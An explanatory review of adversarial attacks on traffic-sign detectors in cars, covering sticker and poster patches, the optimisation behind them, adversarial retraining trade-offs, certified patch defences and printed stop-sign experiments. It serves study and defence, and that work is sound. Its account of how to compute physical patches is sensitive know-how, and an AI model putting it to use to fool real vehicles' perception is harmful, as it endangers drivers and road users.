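# Adversarial attacks on traffic-sign recognition in automated driving, and retraining on adversarial driving scenarios

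## How a car reads traffic signs and what an adversarial attack is

Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) is the part of a driving system that finds and identifies traffic signs in camera images. Some cars only show the result to the driver, while others also act on it. The technology is common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that at least thirteen use a windshield camera for TSR.

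Current systems increasingly rely on neural networks, programs that learn from labelled example images instead of hand-written rules. Someone can make such a network miss a sign or mistake it for another by changing the sign slightly, for instance with a sticker, even though a person still reads it correctly. An input changed on purpose in this way is called an adversarial example. The obvious remedy is to collect such failures, add them to the training images and retrain the network. It is harder than it looks to determine whether the retrained network is more accurate, partly because "accurate" and "adversarial" each have more than one meaning.

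### From the camera frame to a driving decision

Menon (2026) explains in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* that the camera sits near or behind the inside mirror. It sends each frame to an object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class, such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. The system drops every box that scores below a set threshold.

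A detection in a single frame is weak evidence of a sign, because billboards, yard-sale notices and licence plates all tend to cause false detections (Wilson, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2021, *Object Tracking and Geo-localization from Street Images*). The next step, tracking, therefore links detections across frames. Wilson and colleagues built a tracker for mapping American road signs from images taken about eight metres apart. A network estimates how likely it is that two detections show the same physical sign, a matching algorithm uses these estimates to pair detections from frame to frame, and a weighted average turns each chain of detections into one sign at one position. A tracker in a car does the same task on video with more closely spaced frames.

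Tracking also bridges short gaps, typically of less than three seconds according to Wang and colleagues. Some production cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its position (spatial memorization). In an on-road case study in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) attached recognised signs and the rules they stand for to positions on a map. A car with such a map could check the camera against it, so an attacker who fools the camera would not automatically fool the car.

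The car then shows the result on the instrument cluster, the infotainment screen or a head-up display. The timing depends on the sign. The cars that Wang and colleagues tested showed a new speed limit only when they were halfway past the sign, because the limit applies from there. A stop sign has to appear earlier to be useful.

In an automated car, the sign reading also feeds the driving software. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides that software into three parts: perception, which turns sensor data into a list of surrounding objects; planning, which chooses a path; and control, which steers and brakes to follow it. Traffic-sign recognition is part of perception. A misread sign causes a driving error only if planning and control don't correct for it.

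### One-stage and two-stage detectors

A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions of the image that may contain an object, then classifies each region and refines its box (*Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting*, 2022). A one-stage detector, such as those in the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, skips the proposals and predicts boxes and classes in one pass. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) reports that one-stage detectors are generally much faster and somewhat less accurate. It names one exception, RetinaNet, which beats Faster R-CNN because its training gives little weight to easy patches of background.

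Many detectors separately predict how likely a location is to hold any object (the objectness score) and which object it would be (the class probabilities). *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) describes one that predicts boxes, objectness and class probabilities for every cell of a grid. Newer designs drop the separate objectness score. YOLOv8, for example, predicts its confidences directly and has separate branches for box and class (*Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, 2025). With either design, an attacker can make the detector miss a sign by lowering its confidence. If the threshold is 0.5 and a sticker lowers the confidence for a stop sign from 0.8 to 0.3, the detector no longer reports the sign, even though the network has not confused it with anything else.

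Detectors often put several boxes on the same sign. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes the boxes that overlap it. *YOLO26* (2025) describes a model that skips this step and outputs one box per object directly.

### How to score a detector

The first check is whether the predicted box is in the right place. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this by dividing the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. The usual threshold for a correct match is 0.5.

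Suppose a sign measures 40 by 40 pixels in the image. If a predicted box of the same size is shifted sideways by 10 pixels, it overlaps the true box in 1,200 of the 2,000 pixels the two cover together, so IoU is 0.60 and the box passes. With a shift of 15 pixels, IoU is 0.45 and the box fails. Smaller signs tolerate much smaller shifts, and for a sign 10 pixels wide, a shift of four pixels is enough to make the box fail.

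A box that passes and has the right class is a true positive (TP). Any other box is a false positive (FP), and a sign without a correct box is a false negative (FN). *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) gives the two standard ratios:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose a stretch of road has 10 signs and the detector outputs 12 boxes, 8 of them correct. Precision is 8/12, or 0.67, and recall is 8/10, or 0.80. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, covering part of a sign or scene, that a computer has optimised to cause an error. Someone puts a patch on each of 3 of the 8 signs the detector had found, and it no longer outputs boxes for them. Of the 9 boxes that remain, 5 are correct, so precision drops to 5/9, or 0.56, and recall to 5/10, or 0.50.

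Both ratios depend on the confidence threshold. Lower it, and the detector finds more signs and makes more mistakes. Average precision (AP) takes the whole range into account. The procedure, as *Optimizing the Trade-off between Single-Stage and Two-Stage Object Detectors* (2018) describes it, is to sort the boxes by score, go down the list, note precision and recall each time another sign turns up, and take the area under the resulting curve. Say that the ten signs all belong to one class. If the eight correct boxes also have the eight highest scores, AP is 0.80. If the four false boxes have the highest scores, AP is only about 0.39, although precision and recall over the full list are the same as before. (Some benchmarks smooth the curve first and would arrive at a higher figure.)

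Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. The COCO benchmark averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is much stricter, so figures from the two are not comparable. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) reports a COCO mAP of 40.9 to 57.5 out of 100 for five sizes of the model, which take 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image.

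A detector can stop recognizing one class of sign with almost no drop in its mAP. In a dataset with 313 sign classes, a detector whose AP for stop signs fell from 0.80 to zero would lose less than 0.003 of its mAP. A high mAP, or a rise in mAP after retraining, is therefore weak evidence that a detector is safe from an attack on one important sign.

### What an attacker can aim for, and with what knowledge

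A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, an appearing attack makes it report a sign that is not there, and a misclassification attack makes it locate a sign correctly but assign the wrong class, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. Wang and colleagues treat stickers as the practical way to hide a sign and a poster covering the whole sign face as the practical way to make a false one appear. *DARTS* (2018), an early study, instead created false signs by altering logos and blank round signs until a classifier read them as traffic signs.

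The road with ten signs shows how differently these attacks register in the scores. Each row below changes three boxes.

| Situation | Boxes | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Hiding: three correct boxes vanish | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Misclassification: three correct boxes change class | 12 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Appearing: three false boxes join the rest | 15 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

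An evaluation that measured only recall would miss the appearing attack. The scores also do not measure danger. Recall is the same whether a speed-limit sign is hidden or misclassified, but a hidden sign leaves the car with the old limit, while a misclassified one gives it a new and wrong limit.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model and can calculate which changes to the sign lower its confidence most. In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't know the target's internals, so they compute the pattern on a different model, the surrogate, in the hope that it also works on the target. Carmakers do not publish their TSR software, so a transfer attack is the realistic option for an outsider. Wang and colleagues therefore computed their patches on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, one detector of each type, before testing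 them on real cars. A white-box result shows that one network has a weakness, but it is much weaker evidence that an outsider with a printer could exploit a car on the road.

Studies usually report an attack success rate, which depends on what they counted. A patch that hides a sign in 90% of frames has a 90% success rate per frame, but its success rate per drive may be close to zero if the car needs to detect the sign in only one frame.

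### Cropped signs and whole scenes

The images in a dataset limit which attacks a study can measure. Some datasets contain pictures already cropped to about the size of the sign and others contain entire street scenes with boxes marked in them, a distinction that Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) draw in *Synset Signset Germany*. A classifier for cropped signs normally has to choose one of its sign classes for every picture. It can misread a sign, but it has no way of missing one, and a hiding attack has no meaning there. Five datasets come up again and again:

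- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, tests cropped signs. Ruhr University Bochum's *GTSRB dataset* page lists more than 50,000 images with one sign each, from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels. *DARTS* used them at 32 by 32. A sister dataset of whole scenes, Ruhr University Bochum's *German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, has only 900 images.
- LISA covers American signs in whole frames. UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* has 7,855 annotations of 47 sign types on 6,610 frames. It comes with tools for cutting the signs out, so an attack "on LISA" may well concern crops only.
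- COCO is a general collection of whole everyday scenes, about 328,000 images with 7.7 objects each on average according to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025). Stop signs are one of its classes. Ready-made detectors trained on COCO are free to download, which makes the stop sign a convenient target. But COCO has no class for speed limits, and a detector trained on it alone cannot mistake a stop sign for one.
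- ARTS, also American, tests whole scenes. Its second version has 25,544 road images of 1920 by 1080 pixels with 199 sign classes, and Wilson and colleagues give a GPS position for every annotated sign. Wang and colleagues used ARTS to train their speed-limit detectors.
- The Mapillary dataset tests whole scenes from all over the world. Ertler and colleagues collected 100,000 images, fully annotated 52,453 of them, and defined 313 sign classes.

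TS-1M, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2026, has over a million images in 454 categories, but these too are cropped signs, so the dataset is unsuitable for studying detection despite its size. Zhao and colleagues also caution that high accuracy on a benchmark may not carry over to real roads.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Research on automated driving also uses the word "adversarial" when nobody has tampered with the sign. Ding and colleagues describe a family of methods they call adversarial generation, in which a program proposes driving scenes, runs the system under test on them, and adjusts its proposals towards the scenes on which the system does worst. Still scenes are enough for a detector that processes one frame at a time. One method in their survey searches over the positions of vehicles and renders the camera image for each arrangement to find images on which the detector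 fails.

For traffic signs, such a search might find a speed-limit sign with a low sun behind it, or a stop sign half hidden by a parked van. An adversarial scenario is a realistic scene chosen because the model fails on it. A counterexample is a generated scene that the model gets wrong and for which the correct answer is known.

The literature mixes the two meanings. Ding and colleagues list the vehicle positions under the same heading as an object whose optimised shape hides the car carrying it from laser-scanner detection. Such an object is a form of tampering, more similar to a patch on a stop sign than to a low sun.

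The distinction between adversarial patches and ordinary failures matters because training against one need not help with the other. A patch is a pattern computed against a particular network, and ordinary roads contain nothing like it. A network could learn to ignore such patterns without getting better at reading a sign in glare. In ordinary scenes, networks misread signs that cover too few pixels or belong to a class that hardly appeared in the training images. More images of such signs may well help, but they contain no patches to learn from. An attacker can also compute a new patch against the retrained network, while glare does not change in response to retraining. Experiments are needed to find out whether both weaknesses share a cause, such as relying on one small part of the sign. If they do, training against one would help with the other.

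The expectation to be tested is that retraining a detector on attacked images, or on scenes found by searching for its failures, will make the next model version (the next trained release) more accurate. "More accurate" could mean higher clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary, unattacked images), higher robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked images for a stated set of attacks), or fewer failures when someone searches for bad scenes again. A new version can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. Even when its overall score rises, it can miss signs that the old version found. If the old version found 8 of 10 signs and the new one finds 9, the new version may have picked up both signs that the old one missed and lost one that the old one always found.

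## What the mathematics predicts about attacks and retraining

An attack on a sign detector is the same kind of calculation as the detector's training. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. Writing both as formulas shows how much of the hoped-for improvement follows from retraining itself, and how much depends on facts about roads and networks that we can learn only from experiments.

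### The attack as an optimisation

Suppose an attacker wants to put a sticker on a stop sign. They look for the pattern δ that achieves

max over δ of E<sub>t∼T</sub> [ L( f( t( (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ ) ), y ) ]

In the formula, x is a flat picture of the sign. The mask m has ones where the sticker may go and zeros elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the innermost brackets hold the sign with the pattern pasted into the allowed area. The transformation t turns this into what a camera would see from one distance and angle, in one kind of light. The detector is f, the correct answer is y (a box around the sign with the class "stop sign"), and the loss is L. E<sub>t∼T</sub> is the average over transformations drawn from a distribution T that the attacker chooses.

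*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defines the allowed area in the same way and lets the attacker put any pixel values inside it. For a hiding attack, the loss can be the negative of the detector's confidence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also averages over many images, so that one pattern works in many scenes, and adds a penalty that makes the pattern smoother.

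*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which is based on the average over views. Earlier patterns often stopped working when the angle or light changed slightly. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that some researchers concluded that physical attacks were not feasible.

To illustrate the effect of averaging with invented numbers, suppose a sign has three equally likely views, from 30, 20 and 10 metres, and the detection threshold is 0.5. A pattern computed only for the view from 20 metres lowers the confidence to 0.05 there but leaves it at 0.80 in the other two. A pattern computed for all three views lowers it to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.45. The average confidence is 0.55 with the first pattern and 0.40 with the second, so the formula favours the second, which keeps the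 confidence below the threshold in every view.

To find such a pattern, the computer draws a batch of random views at every step and changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the average loss over the batch. This requires the network's gradients, and therefore white-box access to the target or to a surrogate. Athalye and colleagues attacked an image classifier with 1,000 images, each tested under 1,000 random transformations, and it chose the attacker's class 96.4% of the time on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photos of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photos and the baseball an espresso in 59. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), later work extended EOT to the Faster R-CNN detector by also averaging over its region proposals.

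T only approximates the real world. Athalye and colleagues had to approximate lighting, camera noise and printing errors, and they found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger, more visible change. If one good detection is enough for the car, the attacker also has to raise the loss in the view where it is lowest, which is harder than raising the average.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

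Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack inside the training objective:

min over θ of E<sub>(x,y)∼D</sub> [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, D for the distribution of images and correct answers, and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner step holds the network fixed and searches for the most damaging change to each image. For this search, Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the change back into S if it has left, and repeats. The outer step holds the attacked images fixed and adjusts θ to lower the loss on them. The inner step then starts again, because the old attacks may no longer be the most damaging ones for the updated network.

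Engineers who collect attacked images once and add them to the training set skip this repetition, so their images solve the inner problem only for the old version of the detector.

If training brought the loss close to zero for every change in S, no attack in S would work. This guarantee covers only changes in S. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel by a small amount, so their S excludes stickers, which change a few pixels by a large amount. A developer can instead define S as a set of stickers, but the guarantee would then exclude glare, snow and small changes to the whole image.

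In the formula, S includes leaving the image unchanged, so the inner maximum can never be lower than the clean loss. Adversarial training therefore minimises an upper bound on the clean loss, whereas ordinary training minimises the clean loss itself. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, ordinary training would reach the lowest clean loss the network can achieve, and adversarial training could at best equal it. Adversarial training can therefore improve clean accuracy only when conditions fall short of this ideal, most obviously when there are too few training images.

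*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports this pattern in image classifiers. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, but lowered it when the full training sets were used. Traffic-sign datasets contain both very common and very rare classes, so adversarial training might conceivably raise a detector's clean accuracy on the rare classes and lower it on the common ones.

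### A case where robust and clean accuracy must conflict

Tsipras and colleagues also construct a toy problem in which no classifier can do well on both measures, however much data it has. Each example belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature equals the correct class in 95% of examples and has the opposite value in the rest. Each of the d weak features is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted by a tiny amount η towards the correct class.

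With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 indicates the correct class in 99.9% of examples. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on this average. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the weak features' means to the wrong side of zero, and that classifier's accuracy falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The same shift barely changes a strong feature whose value is +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

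No cleverer classifier escapes the conflict. If p is the reliability of the strong feature and a classifier's clean error is at most e, then Tsipras and colleagues prove that

robust accuracy ≤ e × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The strong feature is wrong in 5 of every 100 clean examples, so a classifier that makes only one mistake per 100 must overrule it in at least four of those five. After the attack, 95 of every 100 examples look just like those five, with the strong feature indicating one class and the weak features the other. The classifier overrules the strong feature in at least four-fifths of them, but the strong feature is now right, so the classifier gets at most 19 of every 100 examples right.

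Adversarial training works as intended in this toy problem. Tsipras and colleagues show that, for a standard type of linear classifier, it raises robust accuracy from below 1% to 95% and lowers clean accuracy from above 99% to 95%.

The proof does not establish that the same conflict holds for sign detectors, because it relies on assumptions that may not hold on the road. The most important is that the best robust feature is wrong in 5% of cases. Road authorities choose the shapes, colours and symbols of signs so that people can tell them apart. If these features identified the sign in 99% of images, the same formula would allow a classifier to reach 99% on both measures, and the conflict would practically disappear. The proof also assumes that the attacker can shift every feature a little, whereas a sticker changes one area completely and may cover the robust feature itself. Finally, the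 toy classifier only chooses between two classes, whereas a detector must also find each sign and place a box around it.

Robustness and accuracy may still conflict. Tsipras and colleagues point out that a network may rely on brittle features even where a robust solution exists, and would then lose accuracy when training removes those features. A distant sign, just a few pixels wide, could also force the network to use weak cues.

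*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) traces the trade-off to shortcut correlations, cues that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, a detector might learn to associate a certain kind of sign with a certain kind of pole. Training that removes such a shortcut lowers accuracy on familiar roads but protects it on unfamiliar ones. A small drop in accuracy on test images from the same source as the training images therefore does not always mean that the detector will serve the driver less well.

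### Retraining on failures changes the mix of scenes

Adding difficult scenes to the training set changes the distribution D. Training minimises the average loss over this set, and difficult scenes now make up a larger share of it than of real driving.

Here is an invented example. Hard scenes are 1% of driving. The old version of a detector makes errors in 60% of them and in 2% of all other scenes, so its average error is

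0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.58%

Retraining cuts the error in hard scenes to 20%, but raises it elsewhere to 2.5%. The new average is

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 2.5% = 2.675%

The new version is much better in the scenes that the engineers worked on and slightly worse overall. To find the break-even point, let w be the share of hard scenes, g the reduction of the error there and c the increase elsewhere. The new version has the lower average error if

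w × g > (1 − w) × c

With w = 1% and g = 40 percentage points, retraining lowers the overall error only if c stays below 0.404 points. The error in ordinary scenes could rise from 2% to about 2.4%, but not to 2.5%. Even if retraining removed every error in hard scenes, the error in ordinary scenes could rise by only 0.61 points before the overall gain disappeared. If g and c are instead fixed at 40 and 0.5 points, retraining lowers the overall error once hard scenes make up more than c / (g + c), or 1.23%, of driving.

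| Share of hard scenes | Average error, old version | Average error, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.58% | 2.675% |
| 1.23% | 2.72% | 2.72% |
| 5% | 4.90% | 3.375% |
| 20% | 13.60% | 6.00% |

The last row shows that when hard scenes fill 20% of the retraining set, the average error on that set falls by more than half. On a road where the share is 1%, the same two versions rank in the opposite order. A small error in estimating the share can also lead engineers to choose the wrong version. If they believe that hard scenes make up 1% of driving when the true share is 1.25%, they will reject the better one.

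Testing on the scenes that the search found doesn't settle whether the retrained version is better overall. The search kept only scenes where the old version failed, so the retrained version can't do worse on them.

Average error may also be the wrong thing to minimize. In the example, the new version is preferable if an error in a hard scene is at least 1.24 times as harmful as an error elsewhere. A missed stop sign in low sun may well be that much more dangerous if the driver can't see the sign either.

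Retraining on hard scenes doesn't necessarily raise the error in ordinary ones. A network with enough capacity might learn the hard scenes without forgetting anything, and what it learns may help elsewhere. For attacks, Mądry and colleagues found that networks need much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. Engineers can also weight the training images to match the proportions of real driving. If hard scenes make up 20% of the training set but 1% of driving, each hard image gets a weight of 0.05 and every other image a weight of about 1.24. The additional hard images still help, because the network sees more varied examples, but they no longer count for more in the training objective than their share of driving.

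### Why a search without failures is not a proof

After retraining, engineers usually search for failures again. Suppose they draw 10,000 scenes at random and the detector fails on none. If its true failure rate were 0.03%, or about one scene in 3,300, this result would still occur about 5% of the time. Random testing can therefore provide evidence against a high failure rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

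A directed search is better at finding failures, but if it finds none, it doesn't provide even this statistical limit, because it did not sample scenes in the proportions of real driving. The search may have got stuck in one region of the possible scenes, or the simulator may be unable to produce a scene that would cause a failure.

Attack searches can also miss the worst inputs. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses it reached were close together, without outliers, which suggests that gradient-based attacks will rarely find anything much worse. But Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist.

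A proof has to cover every input in the set at once, and existing programs can't yet do this for detectors of realistic size. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of sonar detection, calls exact verification of models such as YOLOX infeasible in most cases, and notes that the incomplete methods it uses instead give no formal guarantee. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a detection benchmark that replaces YOLOv2's backbone with a much smaller network and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels. A road image from the ARTS dataset has about 770 times as many pixels.

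### Certified defences against patches

Certified defences avoid this difficulty by changing the system around the network so that a patch can influence only part of the computation. This makes it possible to prove guarantees about the rest. *DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first such defence for object detectors. It compares the detector's boxes with the output of an image classifier that already has a guarantee against patches. If the classifier finds an object that matches none of the boxes, the system raises an alert and makes no prediction.

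ObjectSeeker, the defence that Xiang and colleagues propose, needs no special classifier. For each of 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, it blacks out one side, then the other, and runs an ordinary detector on what remains each time. Wherever a single patch is, any line that misses it produces one image in which the patch is completely blacked out. If the detector still finds the sign in that image, the attacker cannot prevent that detection.

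This produces many duplicate boxes, so ObjectSeeker discards a box from a masked picture if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box from the full picture. An attacker might try to exploit this by planting a box that makes the system discard the good one. But the planted box has to cover most of the good box, so it ends up on the sign as well. In the worst case, the share of the sign that the final box covers is still greater than

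( 0.6 × area of the good box − area of the good box outside the sign ) / area of the sign

If the good box covers exactly half of the sign and nothing else, the final box is certain to cover more than 30% of it. Xiang and colleagues count an object as certified if this guaranteed coverage is above zero for every permitted position of the patch. Certified recall is the share of all objects that are certified.

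The tests used one square patch covering 1% of the image. The figures below are for the YOLOR detector, and the guarantee covers a box on the object but not its class. A patch is "far" if the gap to the object is more than 10% of the image's height and width.

| Position of the patch | VOC, DetectorGuard | VOC, ObjectSeeker | COCO, DetectorGuard | COCO, ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 61.9% | 13.7% | 44.6% |
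| Close to the object | 25.1% | 49.8% | 8.0% | 31.8% |
| On the object | 12.0% | 21.5% | 3.0% | 18.1% |

A sticker on a traffic sign belongs in the bottom row. When ObjectSeeker also guarantees the right class, certified recall for patches on the object drops to 18.0% on VOC and 15.5% on COCO, and it declines further as the patch grows. The guarantee is also weaker than ordinary detection, because a box counts even if it overlaps only a small part of the sign. It covers only attacks that hide a sign, so an attacker can still add a false one.

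These figures cover all object classes, not traffic signs specifically. Small signs are probably harder to protect. In a 1920 by 1080 image, a patch with 1% of the pixels measures 144 by 144 pixels and would completely cover a 40 by 40 sign. A realistic sticker is much smaller, but 30 lines across the image are 62 pixels apart in one direction and 35 in the other. At most one or two lines in each direction can cross the sign, which leaves few ways to hide the sticker while keeping a readable part of the sign.

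ObjectSeeker lowers clean accuracy only slightly. When it certifies the class, AP falls from 94.3% to 92.9% on VOC and from 70.3% to 69.3% on COCO. It needs much more computing, however, because it processes 120 masked pictures for every frame in addition to the original. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 frames per second on VOC with several graphics processors and further optimisations. DetectorGuard only doubles the running time, but with YOLOR it raised false alerts on 5.2% of clean VOC images and 2.4% of clean COCO images. For two patches, ObjectSeeker must try pairs of masks. In a small test with two patches of 0.5% each, certified recall for patches on the object was 5.1%.

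A certificate gives a lower limit on a defence's performance, and an uncertified defence can do better against a known attack. Zheng and colleagues tested both kinds on pictures of people with one patch. With YOLOv3, average precision was 32.2% without a defence, 69.2% with ObjectSeeker, which is certified, and 87.4% with NutNet, an uncertified defence that uses a generative model. But NutNet's figure holds only for the patches tested, and they found that attackers who know the defence can often get around it.

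DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker were also the only certified defences among the eleven in that 2025 benchmark. Most newer certificates are for classifiers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) comes closest to detection. It certifies precision and recall for networks that list all the objects in an image without drawing boxes around them. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed but leaves patches of unknown size to future work. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) certifies that a system will detect an attack, and its tests include the cropped German signs of GTSRB.

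ObjectSeeker's certification needs the correct answer, so engineers can run it on a test set but a car can't run it on a live frame. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that classifiers have a related problem. Earlier masking methods issue a certificate only if the prediction stays the same under every mask. If an image already carries a successful patch, the mask that covers the patch changes the prediction back to the correct one, so these methods can't certify the image.

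MRCert applies up to four masks at once to tell clean from patched inputs. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, it classified 81.3% of clean images correctly. Zhou and colleagues could guarantee a correct and certified answer, even after an attack, for 38.7% of images when patches covered about 0.5% of the image, and for 15.6% when they covered about 2%. Such percentages apply to only one set of network parameters, so engineers would have to recalculate them for every retrained version.

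## Experiments with altered images and printed signs

Early researchers disagreed about whether an adversarial pattern could still work after being printed and filmed from a moving car. Much of the disagreement arose because some attacked classifiers for cropped signs, while others attacked detectors.

### The dispute over printed stop signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) introduced an attack called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). Like EOT, RP2 looks for a pattern that works on average over many views, but it adds real photographs of the sign to the simulated views. The pattern is either a poster that covers the whole sign or stickers that cover a few areas and resemble graffiti.

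They built two classifiers and computed the patterns with full access to both. They trained one on LISA to distinguish 17 types of American sign, and it classified 91% of its test images correctly. They trained the other on GTSRB, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and its accuracy was 95.7%. They took 15 photos of each altered sign from 1.5 to 12 metres away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. A photo counted as a success only if the classifier assigned it to the attacker's target class and had correctly classified the unaltered sign from the same position.

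A stop-sign poster and a set of abstract stickers each caused the LISA classifier to output the intended "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photos. Stickers that spelled out words did so in 10. Similar abstract stickers caused the GTSRB classifier to output "Speed Limit 80" in 12 of 15 photos. Some of these successes were narrow. When the abstract stickers were photographed from 1.5 metres at 45 degrees, the LISA classifier assigned a confidence of 0.37 to "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 to "Stop".

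For a road test, the researchers filmed the signs from a car that started about 76 metres away and drove at up to 32 km/h, and evaluated every tenth frame. The poster succeeded in all of these frames. The abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% of frames on the LISA classifier and 87.5% on the GTSRB classifier.

However, Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of every picture by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the stickers made the LISA classifier report the intended speed limit in only 70% of cases and the GTSRB classifier in only 60%. The classifiers still misread the stop sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, so the precision of the cropping affected which wrong sign they reported more than whether they misread the stop sign.

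Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a car's camera captures a sign from many distances, while an adversarial pattern works only at some of them. The car could therefore take the majority result across frames, which would be correct. To test this, they altered 100 photos of stop signs with three attack methods aimed at the YOLO detector, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the printed signs were so small, these distances correspond to a few metres from a real sign. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by the strongest method. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 28% and 27%, so the attack had practically no effect.

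The result at 1.5 metres is weak evidence, because YOLO also missed nearly three-quarters of the unaltered signs. One set of patterns, which the researchers had computed against a sign classifier, disrupted YOLO more from further away. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 47% of the altered signs and 67% of the unaltered ones, but at 1.5 metres it found only 7% and 30%. Lu and colleagues suggest that these patterns were coarser and therefore easier to make out from a distance. The main limitation is that none of the three methods averaged over different views, so the patterns were not designed to keep working when the distance changed.

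RP2's signs were a harder test, because their patterns did take different views into account. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on RP2's pictures and videos. They found that both detectors spotted the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones, though they published only the resulting videos and no detection rates. They argued that an exact crop removes most of the variation in size and position that a detector has to handle. A detector's boxes are never quite centred on the sign, so the pattern appears in slightly different places.

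This showed that success against a classifier doesn't carry over to a detector. But detectors might still be vulnerable, because RP2 had computed its patterns for the two classifiers and nobody had yet designed any for YOLO. Lu and colleagues claimed only that there was no evidence of a printed sign that fools a detector. Two months later, the same group's *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported fooling both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects, although this took large changes to the image.

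### Attacks designed for detectors

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted RP2 to attack YOLO v2. This detector divides the image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, and it can detect the sign in any of those boxes. The adapted attack therefore lowers the highest stop-sign confidence across all boxes. Early patterns failed as soon as the sign moved within the image, so the researchers also placed and rotated the sign at random while computing the pattern.

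They filmed a stop sign starting 9 metres away and continuing until it left the camera's view, once with a poster over it and once with two rectangular stickers. They then ran Faster R-CNN on the same kind of footage to see whether patterns computed for YOLO v2 would also work against it. The table gives the frames in which the detector did not report a stop sign.

| Detector and place | Poster | Stickers |
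|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

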